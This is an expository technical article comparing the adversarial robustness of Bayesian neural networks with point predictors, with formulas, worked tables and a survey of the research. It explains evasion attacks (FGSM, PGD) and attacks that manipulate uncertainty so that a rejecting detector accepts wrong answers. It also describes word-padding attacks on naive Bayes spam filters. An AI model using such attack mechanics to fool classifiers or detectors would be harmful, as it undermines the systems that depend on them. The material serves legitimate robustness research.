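# Adversarial robustness of Bayesian and probabilistic predictors compared with point predictors

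## Point predictions, predictive distributions and adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In image recognition, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice, yet the model switches from the right class to a wrong one, often with high confidence. Such inputs exist for neural networks across many vision and language tasks.

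Most models in this research are point predictors, which predict from a single fitted setting of their parameters. A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions from many settings, giving more weight to settings that the training data make more probable. The variation among these predictions also indicates how uncertain the overall prediction is. Researchers disagree about whether the averaging and the uncertainty estimate make a model harder to fool.

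### One classifier, two ways of predicting

A neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits takes an image $x$ and uses its weights $w$ to compute a score for each of the ten digits. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all ten exponentials, which gives a probability $p(y \mid x, w)$ for each digit $y$.

Ordinary training searches for one good setting of the weights, $\hat{w}$, by minimising the sum of the prediction errors on the training data, usually with a penalty on large weights. Every later prediction is $p(y \mid x, \hat{w})$, which is a point prediction even though it consists of probabilities. The ten probabilities measure how ambiguous the image is according to one network. They do not show whether different weights that fit the training data equally well would have given a different answer.

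The Bayesian treatment starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights before any data come in. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$, the probability of the training labels under given weights, to yield the posterior:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w).$$

The two treatments are closely related. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that if the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero and the training error is the negative log-likelihood, then $\hat{w}$ is a mode of the posterior (one of its peaks). Ordinary training finds this one set of weights and ignores the rest of the posterior.

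A Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps the distribution and predicts with the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_i), \qquad w_i \sim p(w \mid \mathcal{D}).$$

The integral has no closed form for a neural network, so in practice one draws $M$ weight settings from the posterior, runs the image through the network with each setting, and averages the output probabilities. If three samples assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to the digit 4, the averaged prediction is 0.6, whereas a point predictor with the first of these settings would give 0.9. Averaging the weights instead would produce another point predictor.

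Point predictors fit into the same formula as a special case. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) treats a point predictor as a BNN whose posterior is a single infinitely narrow spike at $\hat{w}$. The same attack can then be run on both kinds of model and the results compared directly.

### Getting at the posterior

The posterior over a modern network's weights has millions of dimensions and many separate peaks. Nobody can compute it exactly, so any test of "Bayesian robustness" is a test of a particular approximation. These approximations differ greatly in how much computation they need and how closely they match the true posterior.

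**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** simulates a particle sliding over a surface defined by the posterior density and records its position at intervals. Over a long enough run, the recorded positions are samples from the true posterior, which is why researchers treat HMC as the gold standard. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on a 20-layer image classifier using 512 of Google's TPU chips. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

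Even with that much computation, convergence is imperfect. Izmailov and colleagues compared variation between independent runs with variation within each run, and about 91% of the predicted probabilities on the image dataset CIFAR-10 met a common convergence criterion. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the same samples and found that the runs differed by up to 8% in accuracy on some kinds of corrupted image. The gold standard is therefore somewhat approximate, and more so away from clean data, where adversarial inputs lie.

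Feng and colleagues put the practical limit of HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters, but other sampling methods have since been used on much larger networks. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, collect results for samplers on networks of 11 to 73 million parameters. They report that, with a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the ordinary training that precedes it. They also defend leaving out the accept-or-reject step that corrects the simulation's numerical error, because they think the error from having too few samples matters more in networks of this size.

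**Variational inference** replaces sampling with optimisation. One picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and looks for the member that maximises

$$\mathcal{F}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The expectation rewards weights that explain the data, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, penalises departures from the prior. Maximising this quantity is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior. Using independent Gaussians doubles the number of parameters to learn, since each weight needs a mean and a variance. Fitting them still takes much less computation than sampling with HMC. On small networks, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025)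 measured a difference of about two orders of magnitude in the number of operations. However, the fitted distribution usually settles around one peak of the posterior and misses the others, so it tends to understate the uncertainty.

**Monte Carlo dropout** takes even less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. If dropout stays on at prediction time, repeated passes of the same input through the network give different outputs, which can be treated as approximate posterior samples. The repeated passes are the only extra computation, but these samples also cluster around a single peak.

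**Deep ensembles** average the predictions of several networks, commonly five, that start from different random weights and train independently. An ensemble of five takes five times the computation of one network. The method did not begin as a Bayesian one, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that it lacks the formal justification of the others. They still describe it as the de facto standard for uncertainty estimates, and attribute its success to the members landing on different peaks. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles gave predictions closer to those of HMC than standard variational inference did, so the distinction between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods is rather unclear in practice.

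**Gaussian processes** place a prior directly on functions rather than on weights. A kernel function specifies how similar the outputs at two inputs should be. In regression with Gaussian noise, conditioning on the training data gives the predictive mean and variance in closed form. The exact computation grows with the cube of the number of training points, so it is practical only for modest datasets. Classification again requires approximation.

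### Two kinds of uncertainty

An averaged prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy or because the posterior samples disagree. Noise causes aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce. For example, the best prediction for a fair coin is still half heads and half tails after any number of observed flips. Disagreement among the samples reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right parameters and normally shrinks with more data.

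Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out a way to separate the two for BNNs. It uses entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which is zero bits when one class has probability 1 and, for two classes, reaches its maximum of one bit at 0.5 each. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it splits as follows:

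$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_{w}\,p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\,H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from the label of $x$. In practice, one computes it by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total predictive entropy.

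The table works this out for two classes and a posterior of only two samples.

| Probability of class A under the two samples | Averaged prediction | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Whether the two sampled networks give 0.99 and 0.01 or both give 0.5, the averaged prediction is 0.5 and its entropy is 1 bit. In the first case, each network is nearly certain and has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic. In the second, each network has an entropy of 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. A point predictor has only one network, so its epistemic part is zero for every input, however unusual.

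This suggests a way to detect adversarial inputs. If an altered image lies far from anything in the training data, the posterior samples should disagree about it, and the system can reject inputs with high uncertainty scores. However, Smith and Gal point out that epistemic uncertainty can never exceed total uncertainty, because aleatoric uncertainty cannot be negative. An attacker who pushes the averaged prediction to 0.99 for a wrong class therefore also reduces the epistemic uncertainty to at most about 0.08 bits, even without targeting it.

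Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) criticise the decomposition in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They argue that mutual information behaves incoherently as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and they question whether total uncertainty should be split into a sum at all. The third row of the table illustrates the problem, since the two networks favour opposite classes but the score is only 0.12 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class and the chosen features. Mutual information is still the usual measure. For example, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that the two kinds of uncertainty often cannot be cleanly separated, but uses mutual information because it is widely adopted and has been successful in practice.

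For regression, Depeweg and colleagues give a version that uses variances. The aleatoric part is the average of the variances that the individual samples predict, and the epistemic part is the variance of the means they predict.

### What the attacker may do

Attacks fall into two broad classes. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, which corrupts what the model learns. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a model that has already been trained. Most tests of Bayesian predictors have used evasion attacks.

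An evasion attack needs a limit, because an attacker who could change an image without restriction could replace it with a picture of something else. The usual limit is a radius $\epsilon$ around the original input $x$, so the altered input $x'$ must satisfy $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the most common one for images, every pixel may change, but none by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed $\epsilon$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual $\ell_\infty$ radii are 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

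A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model and its parameters completely and, for a Bayesian predictor, can sample from the posterior. White-box access is the standard assumption in robustness tests because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns what was hidden.

With white-box access the attack becomes an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the permitted input on which the model's loss is greatest:

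$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(p(\cdot \mid x'),\, y\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x'),$$

where $y$ is the true label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates the solution in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(p(\cdot \mid x), y)\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction.

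A linear classifier shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and each pixel enters the score for the correct class with a weight of size 0.05. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction lowers the score by $784 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 3.92$. In a two-class logistic model, that is enough to reduce the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to about 0.27. Because the small changes all lower the score, their total effect grows with the number of pixels.

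Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(p(\cdot \mid x_t), y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns the input to the permitted region after each step. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. PGD is considerably stronger than FGSM. Feng and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network, a point predictor, that classified 99.3% of MNIST test images correctly. At the standard radius, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 37.2%, and PGD with 40 steps reduced it to 1.1%.

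These last figures are robust accuracies. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and attacked versions $x_i'$, robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c\, p(c \mid x_i') = y_i\Big],$$

the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. For a Bayesian predictor $p(c \mid x_i')$ is the posterior predictive distribution, so an attack counts as a success only if it changes the class with the highest averaged probability. Fooling one posterior sample is not enough, and the attacker needs the gradient of the loss of the average, which several published tests computed incorrectly. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is also only an upper bound on true robustness. A better attack may find adversarial inputs that a weaker one missed, and ruling them out altogether takes a proof.

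### Three targets in a Bayesian predictor

If a classifier reports only a class, an attacker can target only the label. A Bayesian predictor gives the attacker more to target, and *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) provides a general way to describe the possible targets.

An attack on the *label* works as above, except that it targets the averaged prediction instead of a single network's output. In regression, the equivalent attack moves the predictive mean towards a value the attacker chooses.

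An attacker can lower a model's uncertainty on a misclassified input so that a system that rejects uncertain inputs accepts the wrong answer. The attacker can also raise the uncertainty on legitimate inputs so that the system rejects them, without needing to change the predicted label. Arce and colleagues treat both the predictive mean and the entropy as expectations $\mathbb{E}[g(x', y)]$ under the posterior predictive distribution, and their attack minimises the distance between that expectation and a target value.

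The third target is the *whole predictive distribution*. Here the attacker specifies a complete distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and searches within the radius for the input whose posterior predictive distribution comes closest to it:

$$\min_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})\big).$$

Someone attacking an insurer's model, for instance, might want it to forecast a low claim with a narrow margin of error, so that nobody checks the forecast. But different samples can produce the same predictive distribution, as 0.99 and 0.01 do when compared with two samples of 0.5. An attacker who matches the target distribution exactly may therefore still leave a large epistemic uncertainty that a monitor could detect.

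## Why attack and defence research has concentrated on point predictors

RobustBench, a project that ranks defences, counts more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. The literature on Bayesian predictors is far smaller. When Feng and colleagues looked for papers that claimed robustness for Bayesian neural networks (BNNs), had public code and had not already been refuted, they found four. The two counts measure different things, but researchers who work on Bayesian models see the same imbalance, and in June 2025 Arce and colleagues described the susceptibility of these models to attack as "remaining underexplored".

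Researchers state some of the reasons themselves, such as how much computation a posterior requires. Other reasons are inferences from how benchmarks, training methods and Bayesian statistics developed.

### Deployed models and the shared benchmark

Most models in use are point predictors. *Liberty or Depth* (2020), which argues for BNNs, concedes that the best-performing production systems often rely on large deterministic (fixed-weight) networks. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that industry adoption of Bayesian deep learning is limited and that its research community remains relatively small. These are passing remarks, not survey results, but they come from advocates of Bayesian methods, who had little reason to understate how widely those methods are used. Attack research probably followed deployment, because attacks matter more when people use the model.

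The shared benchmark also favours point predictors. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks defences under identical conditions, because many published defences had looked robust only under weak attacks. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the inputs that the previous ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong class, and the fourth uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly after all four.

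RobustBench accepts only models with a "fully deterministic forward pass", meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Croce and colleagues argue that randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, which weakens standard attacks even when adversarial inputs exist. Averaging over the randomness often helps the attacker but is not always sufficient. The predicted class may also change between runs, so robust accuracy needs a different definition. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that their rule may bias the leaderboard, and promise to relax it once a reliable standard test for random models exists. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) has the same rule and ranks defences against several kinds of alteration at once, including colour shifts and small spatial distortions.

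The rule excludes Monte Carlo dropout in its usual form, which draws new random masks for every prediction, but it does not exclude Bayesian predictors in general. A predictor that always averages the same 50 networks, sampled once from the posterior, qualifies because it is a deterministic function with ordinary gradients. A Gaussian process with closed-form predictions also qualifies. The form for new RobustBench entries even has a field for the number of forward passes.

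Even so, the benchmark's downloadable collection of models has no entry labelled Bayesian. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page reproduces the list as of August 2025, with 165 entries for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection). The public leaderboard has a few more models than this collection. An ensemble of three networks is one of the listed models most similar to a Bayesian predictor, and its robust accuracy is 51.56% on CIFAR-10 at the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius. The best single network reaches 73.71%, and an ordinary undefended network scores 0.00%.

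The rule cannot fully explain the absence of posterior samples, because fixed samples would satisfy it. A more likely explanation is that the leading entries are very large networks that already take a great deal of computation to train and attack, and using a posterior multiplies the computation needed for both.

### The cost of a posterior

Authors state this reason more often than any other. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* calls the computational burden the primary hindrance to Bayesian deep learning and links the small community directly to it. The HMC experiment by Izmailov and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the burden. On CIFAR-10, they ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 simulation steps, and each step needed a gradient over the whole training set. The total is

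$$3 \times (50 + 240) \times 70{,}248 \approx 61 \text{ million}$$

passes through the data, whereas ordinary training commonly takes a few hundred. Izmailov and colleagues wanted a precise instrument for studying posteriors and explicitly did not propose HMC for practical use.

The amount of computation HMC needs has limited the evidence on robustness. Feng and colleagues, who put the practical limit of HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters, attacked HMC posteriors of a four-layer network on MNIST and FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10 they tested only approximations that need less computation. Their results on CIFAR-10, the dataset that defence research uses most, therefore leave out the most faithful posteriors.

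Attacking a posterior also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to differentiate through every sample. Feng and colleagues used ten posterior samples at each of the 40 steps of PGD, so each image needed 400 gradient computations instead of 40. Modern sampling methods may keep many more samples. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction with recent sampled BNNs can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work. An attack that used all the samples would face that slowdown at every step.

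Researchers disagree about how much slower sampling still is than ordinary training. Sommer and Rügamer attribute part of the slow adoption to persistent misconceptions. They say sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as ordinary training but no longer does. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes this family of sampling methods as computationally intensive and scaling poorly to high-dimensional models. The disagreement is partly about which samplers to count, since Sommer and Rügamer rely on recent ones that skip the exact correction step.

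The compute required explains the shortage of tests on accurate posteriors much better than it explains the shortage of tests on Bayesian predictors generally. Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra compute for training, and Smith and Gal were already using it on a 50-layer network in 2018. Some Bayesian predictions now also take little compute with prior-fitted networks, which learn in advance to output an approximate posterior predictive distribution in a single pass.

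### A defence designed for one set of weights

The most successful defence, adversarial training, solves a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_i', w),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation attacks each training image, usually with PGD, while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation then changes the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Training alternates between the two and ends with one weight vector $w$.

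Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) state in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* that the method was designed for point estimates and has no built-in way to protect a whole predictive distribution.

The obstacle is partly mathematical. Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, a probability for the observed label under given weights. With $\mathcal{L} = -\log p$, the worst-case loss corresponds to the lowest probability that the attacker can force on the true label:

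$$\exp\Big(-\max_{x'} \mathcal{L}\Big) = \min_{x'} p(y \mid x', w).$$

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the attacker can move the probability of A anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9 within the radius. The worst-case probability of the true label is 0.4 if that label is A and 0.1 if it is B, since B's probability is lowest when A's is highest. These add up to 0.5 rather than 1, so they are not a probability distribution over the labels. One can still multiply them by a prior and normalise over the weights, but the result is no longer the posterior of an ordinary model of the data. Researchers have proposed several Bayesian forms of adversarial training, all of which have to deal with this problem.

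Feng and colleagues write that, at the usual perturbation radii, only robustness from adversarial training has lasted. Anyone who wanted a robust model therefore started with adversarial training, which produces a point predictor, and researchers tested new attacks on the resulting models.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack on a point classifier succeeds if the predicted class is wrong. Everyone can apply this criterion, and it gives a single number for a leaderboard. Regression has no class boundary, and Arce and colleagues think this is the most likely reason attack research has favoured classification. Their explanation covers regression in general, including point predictors, but the lack of a boundary affects Bayesian work more because so much of Bayesian modelling is regression.

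Attacks on predictive distributions are also harder to compare, because reasonable measures can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose a model's prediction is Gaussian with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. One attack moves the mean to 2.5 without changing the standard deviation, while another halves the standard deviation without changing the mean.

| Measure of the attack's effect | Mean moves from 2 to 2.5 | Standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5 |
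|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean | 0.5 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the original to the attacked prediction (nats) | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The second attack did not change the mean, but its effect measured by KL divergence was about six times that of the first. The right measure depends on what the prediction is for. The second attack would not affect a buyer who uses only the mean, but it would lead an insurer who sets reserves from the upper tail to hold far too little money.

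There was also no established attack to compare against. Arce and colleagues found none as general as their own, so they built a one-step baseline modelled on FGSM. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* reports that Bayesian deep learning as a whole similarly lacks agreed evaluation measures and benchmark datasets.

This reason is weaker for classification, where the usual criterion applies directly to the averaged prediction. The definition did not prevent earlier researchers from running strong label attacks on BNNs.

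### Robustness taken for granted

Some researchers considered it already settled that Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) resist adversarial attack. Feng and colleagues describe a growing body of work that treats the "inherent adversarial robustness" of BNNs as a well-known fact, citing four papers from 2021 as examples. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis, also lists better resistance to attack, better uncertainty estimates and better generalisation as benefits of a Bayesian treatment.

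This belief plausibly discouraged attacks, though this is an inference. Someone who assumes robustness has little reason to spend months trying to disprove it. Feng and colleagues also note that early work on BNN robustness was done largely outside the mainstream literature on adversarial examples. The people with the most experience of breaking defences were mostly working on other models. The first negative result for BNNs that Feng and colleagues could find is from 2021, when Blaas compared an HMC-trained network with an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST and saw no difference in robustness.

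### A different meaning of robustness in Bayesian statistics

Bayesian statisticians had studied robustness for decades before adversarial examples became a topic, but they meant something else by the word. In the tradition associated with James Berger, the worry is that nobody can specify a prior exactly. The analyst therefore replaces the single prior $\pi$ with a set $\Gamma$ of plausible priors and computes how far the conclusion can move:

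$$\Big[\inf_{\pi \in \Gamma} \mathbb{E}_\pi[g(w) \mid \mathcal{D}],\;\; \sup_{\pi \in \Gamma} \mathbb{E}_\pi[g(w) \mid \mathcal{D}]\Big].$$

If the evidence is nine times as probable when a machine is faulty as when it is sound, a prior probability of 0.10 for a fault gives a posterior of 0.50. If all priors from 0.05 to 0.20 are reasonable, the posterior can be anything from 0.32 to 0.69. This range is wide, so the conclusion is not robust to the choice of prior.

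Like the attacker's problem, this is a worst-case calculation, but it varies the prior and keeps the data fixed. An evasion attack varies the new input while the prior and training data stay fixed, so robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to the other.

The best-known negative result in this tradition also concerns the model. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015), showed that a model can be extremely close to the true source of the data, by standard measures of distance between distributions, and still lead to nearly the worst possible conclusion. Their result allows great freedom in choosing small changes to the model, and it does not imply that a small change to an image will fool a BNN with a fixed prior.

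This older tradition may have helped to hide the gap, because a search for "Bayesian robustness" returns a large, mature literature on a different problem. No source here documents this effect, and it is probably the weakest of the explanations.

### Early attacks on probabilistic models

Researchers never entirely neglected probabilistic predictors. Some of the first work on adversarial machine learning concerned spam filters, and Dalvi and colleagues (2004) used a naive Bayes classifier to study a game between a spammer and a filter. Lowd and Meek (2005) attacked naive Bayes filters by adding to spam words that are common in legitimate mail.

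Naive Bayes treats the words $x_j$ of a message as independent once the class is known, so its score is a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{spam} \mid x)}{p(\text{legitimate} \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(\text{spam})}{p(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_j \log\frac{p(x_j \mid \text{spam})}{p(x_j \mid \text{legitimate})}.$$

A message with a score of 6 has a spam probability of 0.998. A word that is twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam adds $-\log 2 \approx -0.69$ to the score. Adding nine such words lowers the score to about $-0.24$ and the spam probability to 0.44, and the recipient can still read the original advertisement.

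These Bayesian spam filters were point predictors despite their name. They used Bayes' rule to classify messages by their words, but they used a single estimate of each word's frequency, taken from the training mail. A posterior over the frequencies would not necessarily have made them more robust. If a filter records only whether each word occurs and puts an independent Beta prior (the standard prior for an unknown probability) on every frequency, its prediction averaged over the posterior is exactly that of a point filter that uses the posterior mean of each frequency, so the same added words defeat both.

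Attacks on properly Bayesian predictors came later. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner broke a detector based on dropout uncertainty. Feng and colleagues credit Grosse and colleagues (2018) with the first attack on Bayesian detection of adversarial inputs, which targeted both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier. Several more studies of Gaussian processes followed between 2019 and 2022.

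Strong attacks on Bayesian neural networks with good posterior approximations remained scarce, as did attacks on anything other than the label. Arce and colleagues could name only a few attacks specific to Bayesian models. Their framework from later in 2025 narrows the gap on the defence side by treating the attacker's alteration as random and averaging over it as well as over the parameters. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which both distributions shrink to a single point.

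## The theoretical case that averaging over a posterior gives robustness

Two mathematical arguments support the claim that BNNs resist attack. The first is that a good posterior makes a model unsure about every input unlike its training data, so an attacker cannot obtain a confident wrong answer. The second is that averaging over the posterior cancels the gradients that attackers follow. Both are proofs about idealised models, and both rely heavily on conditions that a predictor without a posterior could also meet.

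### A model that is never confidently wrong

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, define an adversarial example in terms of confidence. Suppose there are two classes and the model outputs $p$, the probability of class 1. A prediction is confident if $p > 1-\tau$ or $p < \tau$, where $\tau$ might be 0.1. An adversarial example is either an input far from the training data that gets a confident prediction, or a slightly altered input that gets a confident prediction for a different class from the original.

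The proof starts from the symmetries of the data. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all transformations $T$ that leave the label probabilities unchanged, so that $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid T(x))$. Moving a handwritten 4 two pixels to the left belongs to $\mathcal{T}$, because the result is still a 4. Gal and Smith extend the training set by applying every such transformation to every training image. They use this extended set, which may be infinite, to express that the network's architecture already has the symmetries built in, not to train the network.

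An *idealised network* outputs exactly 1 on every extended training point of class 1 and exactly 0 on every one of class 0, which is possible only if no point has both labels. Averaging idealised networks over a posterior gives the same outputs on these points. Because the averaged output is continuous, each extended training point $x$ has a ball of some radius $\delta_x$ around it in which the prediction stays confident and keeps the class of $x$.

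An *idealised BNN* is an average of this kind whose epistemic uncertainty exceeds $H(\tau)$ everywhere outside the balls. $H(\tau)$ is the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, about 0.47 bits for $\tau = 0.1$.

The theorem follows in two steps. An input inside a ball gets a confident prediction of the right class, so it is not adversarial. For an input $x'$ outside all the balls,

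$$H\big[p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})\big] \;\ge\; I(y; w \mid x', \mathcal{D}) \;>\; H(\tau),$$

because total uncertainty is never smaller than epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of a two-class prediction exceeds $H(\tau)$ only if $p$ lies between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, so the prediction is not confident and $x'$ is not adversarial either. Every input is either inside a ball or outside all of them, which completes the proof.

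### What the conditions assume

The condition on uncertainty comes close to assuming the conclusion. An idealised BNN is by definition unsure wherever it is not already right, and the argument then needs only continuity. Gal and Smith acknowledge that their argument is "not an 'existence' proof". They also note that some Gaussian processes would fail the condition, because their uncertainty rises too slowly or not at all when the kernel is unsuitable.

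No continuous model can meet the definition as literally stated. At the edge of a class 1 ball, $p$ is at least $1-\tau$, because it is continuous and above that value everywhere inside. The total uncertainty at the edge is therefore at most $H(\tau)$, and so is the epistemic part, but the definition requires the epistemic part to exceed $H(\tau)$. Requiring only that predictions outside the balls are not confident would repair the definition, but it would also make the circularity plain, because the theorem was meant to establish that there are no confident errors outside the balls.

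The symmetry condition is hard to verify. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) object that one would have to check the architecture against every symmetry of the data, and nobody has a complete list for real photographs. Gal and Smith partly address this by arguing that a network that classifies new test images well must have captured many of the relevant symmetries. Their dropout network classified more than 99% of MNIST test images correctly.

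The balls can also be extremely small, because continuity guarantees only that each has some positive radius. Suppose an altered 4 lies just outside its ball, and the model, choosing between two classes, gives the correct one a probability of 0.45. Gal and Smith would not count this as an adversarial example, because the model is not confident, but it is an error under the usual definition of robust accuracy. The theorem therefore applies to systems that can reject uncertain inputs, and it gives no lower bound on robust accuracy.

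Such systems can avoid errors by rejecting almost every input. Gal and Smith illustrate the problem with a toy dataset from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3, for example. A point's class is the sphere it lies on. The table gives their analysis of several idealised models. Coverage is the share of valid inputs that a model classifies confidently.

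| Idealised model | Confident errors on the spheres | Coverage of the spheres | Confident far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Possible | High | Possible |
| Ordinary network with rotational symmetry | None | Full | Possible |
| BNN | None | Low | No |
| BNN with rotational symmetry | None | Full | No |
| Nearest neighbour with a distance limit | None | Low | No |

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) without rotational symmetry is uncertain about most points on the spheres, because its training data includes only a few of them. With the symmetry, one training point per sphere is enough, since every other point is a rotation of it. An ordinary network with the symmetry also classifies every point on the spheres correctly. The posterior makes the BNN uncertain away from the spheres, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no posterior, can avoid confident predictions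 there equally well by abstaining beyond a set distance.

### The spheres with an accurate posterior

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tested these ideas on a model simple enough for accurate posterior sampling. They fitted logistic regression to the squared coordinates of 1,000 training points in 500 dimensions. The correct boundary is a sphere, which this model can represent exactly. Their attack used PGD to move a point along its sphere to maximize the predicted probability of the wrong class.

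| Method | Average confidence in the true class | Highest probability found for the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Single best weights (MAP) | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 |
| Posterior sampling, symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 |

The MAP (maximum a posteriori) point predictor, which uses the most probable weights, made fewer than one error per 100,000 validation points, yet the attack found a point that it misclassified with near certainty. Sampling from the posterior lowered the probability of the wrong class to 0.558, which is still an error because it is more than half. The symmetric prior encodes the rotational symmetry by clustering the 500 weights around a shared, unknown mean. With this prior, the attack found no misclassified point, and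 the model was fully confident on ordinary data. This fits Gal and Smith's view that a model needs both caution and symmetry.

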